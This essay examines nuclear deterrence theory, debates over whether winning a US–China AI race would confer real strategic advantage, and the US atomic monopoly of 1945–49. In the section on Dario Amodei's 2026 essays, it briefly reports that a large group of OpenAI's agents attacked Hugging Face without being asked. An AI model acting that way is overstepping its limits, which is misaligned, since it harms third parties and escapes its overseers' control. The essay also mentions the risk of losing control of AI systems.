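# Winning an AI arms race, the offence–defence balance and nuclear stability

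## What keeps nuclear powers from striking first?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking, or from taking some other serious step, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them available for use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The most common explanation is that an attacker would have to expect a devastating reply.

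Advances in artificial intelligence have reopened the question of whether that expectation will last. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that if deterrence survives AI, the leading state will grow richer and militarily stronger but will still have to temper its demands for fear of nuclear reprisal. If AI undermines deterrence, they said, the leader could threaten and dominate its adversaries. Which outcome is more likely depends on what makes deterrence work, and strategists developed most of that theory in the late 1950s.

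### The ability to strike second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that two nuclear powers do not deter each other automatically. Many Western commentators had assumed they would in the years after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, objected to comparing the two sides' arsenals as they stood before a war. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, he put the chance of one of them surviving a missile attack on that scale at about one in a million.

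Deterrence therefore depends on what a state would have left after being attacked. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Wohlstetter identified six hurdles to achieving it. A retaliatory force has to operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents. It has to survive the attack. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

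A force must clear all six hurdles, and measures that help at one often hurt at another. Missile submarines are hard to find, but an order may not reach them if the enemy jams long-distance radio or destroys the communication centres. Small missiles are easy to scatter and hide, but they carry fewer decoys and smaller warheads. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, and that strong shelters would raise the number needed to about 60. Scattering bombers over more bases was expensive compared with the missiles needed to destroy them. A missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a bomber squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years, giving the attacker a cost advantage of ten to one or better after allowing for misses and failures.

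The level of damage that counts as "unacceptable" is not fixed. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. He described deterrence as a comparison of risks. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, revolt among its allies or an imminent attack on itself might judge that striking was less dangerous than holding back.

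### Cities or weapons

A state can aim its nuclear weapons at an opponent's cities or at its nuclear forces. Strategists call an attack on the forces *counterforce*. Cities are large and do not move, so a few inaccurate warheads are enough to threaten them. Counterforce requires many accurate warheads and good intelligence about where the enemy's weapons are, but it offers some protection if deterrence fails. Wohlstetter thought that blunting a badly planned attack, together with air defence and shelters, might mean 120 million American survivors instead of 50 million.

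A *disarming first strike*, which some writers call a "splendid" first strike, is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. A weapon that can destroy missiles on the ground could be used either to limit damage during a war or to start one, and the opponent cannot easily tell which its owner intends. Wohlstetter's example was the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to station in Europe. They were too close to the Soviet Union to survive an attack, but they would be potent in a surprise attack against it. He concluded that such a force would tend to provoke a general war.

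Strategists never settled how much counterforce a deterrent needs. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that borrowed Wohlstetter's title, dismissed relying on a "suicidal thrust of revenge" by a few surviving bombers and called for overwhelming strength. Amadae (2015) places the economist Thomas Schelling on the opposing side, as a defender of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Both camps accepted that some of the force must survive an attack.

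### The fear of surprise attack

Secure forces also matter because of what each side believes about the other. Wohlstetter compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunmen in a Western duel, where the one who shoots first may escape unhurt and the one who waits probably dies. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments that fully understood this predicament could still go to war because each feared that the other would strike first out of fear.

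A simplified version of the problem needs only two costs and a probability. Two states face each other in a crisis. If both wait, neither loses anything. A state that strikes first pays a cost *a*, which comes mostly from whatever retaliation the victim can still mount. A state that waits while the other strikes pays a larger cost *b*. Call *p* the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting then costs *p* × *b* on average, while striking costs *a*, so striking is the cheaper choice once

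*p* > *a* / *b*.

Suppose *b* is 100. If both sides have secure forces, the first striker still suffers heavily, say *a* = 80, so a government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking made sense. If the forces are vulnerable, a first strike removes most of the retaliation. If *a* falls to 20, striking makes sense once the government believes the chance of an enemy attack is just over 20 per cent. Neither government wants war, and both would be better off if both waited.

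The suspicion can also feed on itself. Suppose that each government begins with a 2 per cent fear that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and that every point of fear on one side makes that side half a point more likely to attack. The other side notices and becomes more fearful in turn. The fear climbs from 2 to 3 to 3.5 per cent and levels off at 4. If every point adds 0.9 of a point, it levels off at 20 per cent, which is the danger line for the vulnerable forces and far below the line for the secure ones. If every point adds a full point or more, nothing in the arithmetic stops it. (These figures are illustrations. Real governments can also negotiate, wait for better information or put forces on alert, and no one can measure *p*.)

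This reasoning led to the odd conclusion that a state is safer when its enemy's retaliatory forces are safe too, because an enemy confident that its forces would survive an attack has less reason to strike first. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called for "military collaboration with potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war".

Strategists call the condition in which these pressures are weak *strategic stability*. It has two parts: *crisis stability*, in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis, and *arms-race stability*, in which none feels driven to build up its arsenal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that under crisis stability, two sides that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to launch a pre-emptive strike, which is an attack made because the enemy's seems imminent. He adds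 that confidence matters as well as capability, and he expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems than states that doubt theirs.

The two kinds of stability can conflict. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considered a treaty limiting each side's missiles and found that the danger of surprise attack could reverse the usual case for low numbers. Suppose that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, an attacker has to fire 200 to reduce the expected survivors to 100. Against 400, it has to fire two at each, or 800 in all, and against 800, it has to fire three at each, or 2,400. A larger force is therefore harder to disarm, even if the attacker's force has grown in proportion.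 But a rival that sees the larger force being built may reasonably want to build more missiles too.

### How forces survive

Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening, hiding or moving them, or by launching them quickly. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The declarations that supplied official American and Russian data ended with the New START treaty in February 2026, so current figures are based on less information than older ones.

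| | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 225 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | 120 |
| Intercontinental land-based launchers | 400, in silos | 324, in silos and on vehicles | 475, in silos and on vehicles | none |
| Missile submarines (maximum missiles) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) | 4 (64) |
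| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 | none |

Silos are underground launch tubes built to withstand blast. Their locations are known, so the missiles' survival depends on how hard the silos are, how many there are and the possibility of launching before an attack lands. The United States has put a single warhead on each of its 400 silo missiles, so destroying any one silo gains an attacker little. Russia's 40 heavy SS-18 missiles can carry up to ten warheads each. Kristensen and Korda argue that multiple warheads make crises less stable, because one incoming missile can destroy the missiles in several silos and leaders may feel they must fire early or lose their most capable weapons. Russia and the United States have long cited this danger as the reason for keeping missiles on high alert. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

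Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It protects silo missiles but exposes the world to false alarms. Schelling describes the trade-off in *The strategy of conflict*. For a given level of spending, rules that make operators less likely to dismiss a bomber as a seagull also make them more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move and hide. The United States has none, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have tolerated nuclear weapons on their roads. Submarines on patrol are the hardest to find. Britain relies on them entirely and keeps at least one at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. Delays in maintaining its ageing boats have stretched patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150 to 200 days in recent years. Bombers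 can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back if the alarm proves false, but they are exposed on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and Russia spread many of the rest across other airbases.

China's posture is changing fastest. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles and relied on enough of them surviving an attack to retaliate later. It now has more intercontinental launchers than either Russia or the United States, about 320 of them in new silos, though most of its warheads are still in storage. The US Department of Defense believes China is building a launch-on-warning capability, with satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and Korda interpret its new deployments as an attempt to strengthen its second strike, and they consider the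 wish to preserve a secure second strike perhaps the most important motive for nuclear modernisation everywhere.

None of these weapons can be fired in retaliation without an order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, people and links through which a state warns and directs its nuclear forces. States spread these over many sites and channels for the same reason they spread their missiles. In the American system, as Horowitz describes it, a human has to activate the launch message, which automated equipment then carries to dispersed commanders.

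### What a stronger state can demand

Superior strength gives a state less leverage when both sides have secure second strikes. Ordinarily, a state with more money and better weapons can threaten a war that it expects to win. Between nuclear powers, that war could destroy both, so the threat is believable only if the state making it seems willing to run the risk. Winter-Levy, drawing on Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, told 80,000 Hours that such contests depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side has more resolve and cares more about the outcome. A government defending its territory or its own survival usually cares more than a rival that wants a concession. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but Russia can always take steps that raise the risk of nuclear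 escalation on issues that matter enough to Moscow.

The threat of nuclear retaliation limits coercion, but sanctions, espionage, proxy wars and arms races continue. Wohlstetter thought that threatening all-out nuclear war would clearly not work against small provocations, since no one would believe the threat, and he reported European doubts that the United States would accept its own devastation to defend Europe. He also warned that a limited war could raise the danger of a general one, because a sudden defeat makes waiting to strike look riskier. Nuclear weapons do not guarantee immunity from conventional attack either. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

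### Three ways to defeat retaliation

To escape these limits, a state would have to take away its rival's second strike. Lalwani listed three ways to do this in the same interview. The attacker could destroy the rival's forces before they launch, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as the silos. It could disable the rival's command and communications, so that surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could build missile defences good enough to intercept what the rival launches.

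An attacker could combine a first strike with missile defences, so that neither would have to be as effective on its own. The margin for error would still be small. Russia has about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 80 would remain, and if defences stopped half of those, 40 would get through. Britain keeps about that many at sea on any given day as its deterrent.

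## What would winning an AI race achieve?

Many American policymakers and think tanks describe the AI competition between the United States and China as a contest with one winner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* summarises the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins, because it will use that advantage for strategic gain. AGI usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen (2024) asked people who hold this belief what they would do after winning.

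Branwen, an independent writer on AI, addressed his question to supporters of an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The question bears directly on nuclear peace, because the country leading the race will have to coexist with its rival unless it can take away the rival's ability to retaliate, in which case it will have to decide whether to do so.

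### The year after winning

Branwen granted his opponents a good deal. He thought it "highly plausible" that the United States would reach AGI before China, and he allowed it an AI lead of a year, or two at the most. (An AI lead is the time by which one state's usable AI capability is ahead of another's.)

The difficulty starts when the leader reveals its AGI, because other governments then know that AGI is possible and learn more and more about how to build it. They can borrow, steal or imitate the first system, and they have reason to hurry before it is too late. In Branwen's scenario, Xi Jinping realises that he has made a strategic blunder, declares a national emergency and starts a programme that produces a Chinese AGI about a year later. Branwen set out the sequence as a mock business plan with four steps: the United States races and wins, other countries start racing, "???", and "profit!"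 The question marks stand for whatever the leader does in the year when it has millions of AGIs and China has none.

He suggested four ways of using that year. One was that the leader could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, stopping short of nuclear war. This might lengthen the lead, but only if the hacking kept working while the Chinese government knew about it and was rebuilding, and if China did not retaliate severely.

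The leader could also ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland from American aircraft carriers. China can veto any such resolution in the Security Council, and it could answer the strikes with nuclear weapons.

Sharing AGI with the Chinese Communist Party, or licensing it, might placate the party. But a country that hands over the technology gives up the lead it raced to get. Licensing access to systems that stay in American data centres would give away less, but it would also give China less reason to abandon its own programme.

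Finally, the leader could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 per cent. If the American economy grew by 10 per cent that year while China's grew by 4, it would end the year about 6 per cent larger relative to China's than before. That is a great deal of money, but it would not change what either country can demand of the other. Russia can still limit American demands with a far smaller economy than either.

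Some advocates would leave the problem to AGIs. Branwen called "I'll ask the AGIs" an unserious response, because if the only workable plans are ones that a government refuses to carry out, an AGI can only recommend them again. He compared such plans with John von Neumann's advice to attack Moscow with nuclear weapons at once, which he thought could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy but was never going to happen. An exit plan therefore has to work and be one that the people in power are willing to carry out. This objection is incomplete, because a system cleverer than its owners might find an option that nobody has listed, perhaps a new way of verifying a treaty. A government that relied on this would be racing in the hope that such an option exists.

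Branwen also raised the question of willingness when he asked who "you" are in arguments for racing. The person who publishes such an argument will rarely be the person who decides how to use AGI, and both politics and the technology may have changed by the time that decision is made. Branwen expected governments to settle for an easier, stopgap solution whatever the strategists had planned.

### How far the argument goes

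Branwen demanded an explicit plan, but he did not prove that racing is futile, and his post contains no detailed case against any of the four uses of the window. He assumes that the lead would be short and says little about the alternative, which might be a world in which China reaches AGI first. Someone who thinks that coming second would be catastrophic can accept all his premises and still want to race.

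In early 2025, Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, split the case for racing into four claims that advocates usually don't separate. One is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The others are that it would be good for the United States to have this advantage, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to get it is the best option even after rivals have reacted.

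Branwen's scenario most undermines the claim about rivals' reactions, because in it American success prompts the other countries to race. It also suggests that, even if the other three claims were true, a government able to dominate its rivals might be unwilling to do so. Mateusz found that most advocates don't address this problem, because their advice stops at getting powerful AI first.

### Was China racing?

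In November 2024, Branwen remarked that it is easy to win a race "when only one side is racing". He was responding to a description of Chinese science and AI by Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had recently returned from China. If Branwen was right about China, an American crash programme would create the danger its supporters cite to justify it.

Hsu's own words, in the transcript of his podcast, give that reading less support. He reported "quiet confidence" among the Chinese scientists, investors and technologists he met that China would get its AI training done and would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He also said that the government had national plans to build data centres, supply them with power and make the chips for them. People who expect to keep up may see no need to be first, which would fit Branwen's picture of a rival that speeds up only after an American success.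 But Hsu was passing on private conversations that he said he could not describe in detail, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership intended.

Evidence from early 2025 suggested that China's government badly wanted AI but did not see AGI as the key to world power. Mateusz found that AI was one of several major priorities for the Chinese Communist Party, which seemed mostly interested in specific applications and had stated no clear view on seeking dominance through AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

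By 2026 Chinese companies were plainly competing to build the best models, but observers disagreed about how well they were doing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites evaluations over the previous year that consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Those results do not support the claim in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) that Chinese companies had closed the gap with substantial help from the party. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

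According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The article calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. They can also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and they may benefit from espionage.

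Branwen's remark that only one side is racing no longer describes the companies, though none of these findings establishes a Chinese state programme to reach AGI first and use it to dominate other countries. His claim that the leader's success helps its rivals has held up better. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, China has roughly halved its lag by following the United States, and did so before anyone had announced AGI. But knowing how to build a system does not provide the hardware to run it. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

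### Reasons to race anyway

The simplest reason to race is to stop someone else from winning. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, warned that a dictator with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could police a population with obedient robots, detect dissent with near-perfect lie detectors and never again have to fear a coup. He did not think the United States could count on China to show restraint. Someone with this fear may not care much what the United States does with its lead, as long as China does not have one.

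The argument depends on a comparison of risks. Let *d* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance that China gains a decisive advantage, and *H* the harm that this would do. Let *r* be the amount by which racing raises the chance of some other catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system, and *C* the harm of that. Racing is worthwhile if

*d* × *H* > *r* × *C*.

Suppose that the two harms are equally bad and that racing adds 7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it cuts the risk of Chinese domination from 20 per cent to 10, it is worth doing. If China was barely trying and the risk was only 4 per cent to begin with, no American effort could reduce it by enough. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

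Branwen's post suggests that *d* is small and might even be negative, since an American victory would start a Chinese programme where none existed. The physicist Max Tegmark addressed the other side of the comparison, arguing that pursuing American-led dominance through AI is against US national security interests because rivals who cut corners on safety are in a "suicide race", which both lose if either finishes.

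Reaching AGI first also does not prevent a rival from reaching it later. An advocate of racing could answer that this is acceptable, because two countries with comparable AI might deter each other as nuclear powers do. That would be a real plan for ending the race, but it would require the United States only to stay near the front, which is much less demanding than reaching AGI as early as possible. Bauschard (2026) takes a similar position in *The Race to What?*. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter aggression. But he asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to achieve it.

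Other advocates reject the idea that the rival will catch up. If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, an early lead may grow. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and something far beyond it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote more cautiously that a temporary lead might be turned into a durable advantage, but that it was unclear whether a world with a single leading power would last.

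Aschenbrenner compared the likely result with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of 20 or 30 years allowed an American-led coalition to destroy the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Mateusz drew the opposite lesson from the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to install or protect the governments it wanted. A technological lead can win a battle quickly without giving the winner control of what follows. Iraq in 1991 also had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten the United States.

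Branwen would probably reply that a growing advantage still has to be used for something. China will go on building unless the leader uses that advantage to stop it, which would require someone to order hacking, strikes or a disarming attack. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear forces because it could find submarines, sabotage weapons and intercept missiles. If he is right, the leader has an option that Branwen did not list, although it resembles von Neumann's and might also be refused. If he is wrong, the leader may be able to win most wars but still be unable to dictate terms to China.

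A lead could be useful even without domination, because it would give the leader time. Aschenbrenner proposed using some of that time for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of rapid AI progress. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken. For the third step in Branwen's sequence, he proposed a deal with China once it became clear that the United States would win. The United States would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and a set of safety rules. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power, backed by American military strength.

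This is the kind of explicit plan Branwen demanded, and a version of the sharing he mentioned. Its weak point is the promise of non-interference, which the United States would make when China was about to become unable to resist and had the least reason to trust it. Aschenbrenner recognised that a desperate China might try to sabotage the Western effort instead, and gave this as a reason for offering the deal. He also argued that any agreement made while the race was close would be unstable, because either side could gain a huge advantage by breaking out of it. His bargain would therefore work only if the American lead was long enough to remove China's hope of winning, and if the Chinese government then preferred negotiation to a last attempt at disruption.

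Winning one race early might also prevent worse races later. A state with a large and lasting advantage might convince others that competing is pointless, and a few leading powers can reach an agreement more easily than many. This works only if rivals believe the advantage will last. If it looks temporary, a display of strength is more likely to persuade the country that is behind to try harder, as the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, persuaded the United States in 1957. Branwen expected rivals to try harder. He pointed to the American atomic bomb, which made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want their own.

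### Amodei's change of emphasis

Amodei had proposed his own plan, which he called an "entente", in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Mateusz singles it out as the one argument for racing that includes some account of what the leader should do. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, and to autocracies as an incentive to stop competing.

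The entente, as an answer to Branwen, has the same problem as Aschenbrenner's bargain. It offers China benefits but asks China to accept permanent military inferiority, and China might prefer to build its own AI and keep both its independence and the benefits.

In May 2026 Anthropic was still arguing for tighter export controls and action against distillation to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028, and said the alternative was a destabilising neck-and-neck race. By September Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and that democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress,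 then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei wrote that people who had earlier called for a pause never explained what to do with the extra time. This is close to the question Branwen asked about winning. Amodei now proposed using the time to study how current models go wrong. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

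In 2024 the lead over China was supposed to give democracies enough power to set the terms on which the world received AI. In 2026 Amodei valued it chiefly as room to slow down. He argued that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed, so they should keep it as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

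A lead could be used to make time for safety research, which doesn't require attacking or subduing anyone. China could still reach AGI later, though, and the lead must be large enough to allow a delay. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and keep their current pace, a six-month American delay would use up nearly all of the gap. ChinaTalk expects a smaller loss, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, although he warns that China could erase much of the lead by stealing models or methods. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating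 the pace of AI.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described the country as a grave danger.

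The American reaction again raised Branwen's question about who "you" are. The heads of several rival AI companies supported Amodei, but President Donald Trump opposed slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his reasoning as "whoever wins AI wins". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he did not think the industry should regulate itself, and he noted that Amodei's company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei can decide how Anthropic spends its lead, but he cannot commit the United States to spending its lead on safety or to offering China a bargain.

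## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Branwen uses these years as his main example of winning a race without a plan for what comes next. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, he argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked "then what?" once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. By then, he writes, the need to beat Hitler to the bomb had become irrelevant and "an outright propaganda lie".

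### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb was sincere at first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and several of the physicists who pressed for American and British programmes were refugees from the Nazis. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started sooner.

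German officials were reaching the opposite conclusion at about the same time. They thought a bomb would take immense effort and probably come too late to affect the war. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Germany continued reactor research on a small scale.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no serious progress, because agents could easily account for the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while Germany might have enough raw material. In November 1944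 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called them irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have had some doubt until Allied troops seized the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

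Branwen is therefore right that the original reason for the project had disappeared before there was a bomb to use. It was weak by the end of 1943, very weak by November 1944 and gone when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The charge of a "propaganda lie" is harder to support, because the project was secret until Hiroshima and the government made no public case for it. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told the few members of Congress who knew about the project that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he said that it *had been* in one. Groves's caution was convenient for him, but it also reflected a common problem in intelligence work, since failing to find a bomb programme does not prove that none exists.

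The bomb programme continued because its purpose had changed. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany. The bomb had been meant to deter Hitler, but it became a weapon for use against a country that could not retaliate with one of its own. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory when the German threat faded.

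Some people did ask Branwen's question at the time, but none of them had the authority to act on the answer. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr interested Roosevelt in approaching the Soviet Union to prevent an arms race, but Winston Churchill opposed the idea and Roosevelt deferred to him. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers acquired the same weapons.

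### Very few bombs

For most of the monopoly, the United States had few nuclear weapons to threaten anyone with. The table gives the US Department of Energy's (1993) official figures. Gartner's figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher throughout. The official figures are probably the better guide, because the department inherited the programme's records.

| Year | Bombs in stockpile, Department of Energy | Built that year | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs in stockpile, Gartner |
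|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

Even these numbers overstate the force's strength. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. Only specially modified B-29 bombers, code-named Silverplate, could carry them. The air force had 15 of these bombers in August 1945 and 23 at the end of the first year of Strategic Air Command, the new headquarters for long-range bombers. About 15 months later it had 35. Accuracy was also poor. In a July 1946 test, after months of practice, a crew missed its target, a battleship painted bright red, by nearly half a mile.

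Secrecy made planning almost impossible. In January 1946 military planners proposed using 196 atomic bombs against 20 Soviet cities, when the country had no more than nine. They did not know the size of the stockpile, and President Harry Truman was not briefed on it until that September. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, was still complaining in a 1949 speech: "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of the speech.

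According to Moody's *Building a strategic air force* (1995), the US government decided to build a strong atomic striking force only at the end of 1947, more than halfway through its four-year monopoly, and tight budgets slowed the work even then. A war plan of early 1949 called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities and industrial centres, including eight on Moscow, but the stockpile at the end of 1948 was only 50.

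### The offer of international control

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious American attempt to turn the monopoly into a lasting settlement. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his representative, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every stage of nuclear production that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect all countries. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

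The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance of passing in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

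Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and abandoned its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its engineers would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have surrendered its main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. A better-designed offer might also have failed, because Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. Aschenbrenner's proposed AI bargain would face the same problem of who moves first.

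### Berlin

The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the United States. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. In June Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain. Newspapers noted that they were the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949.

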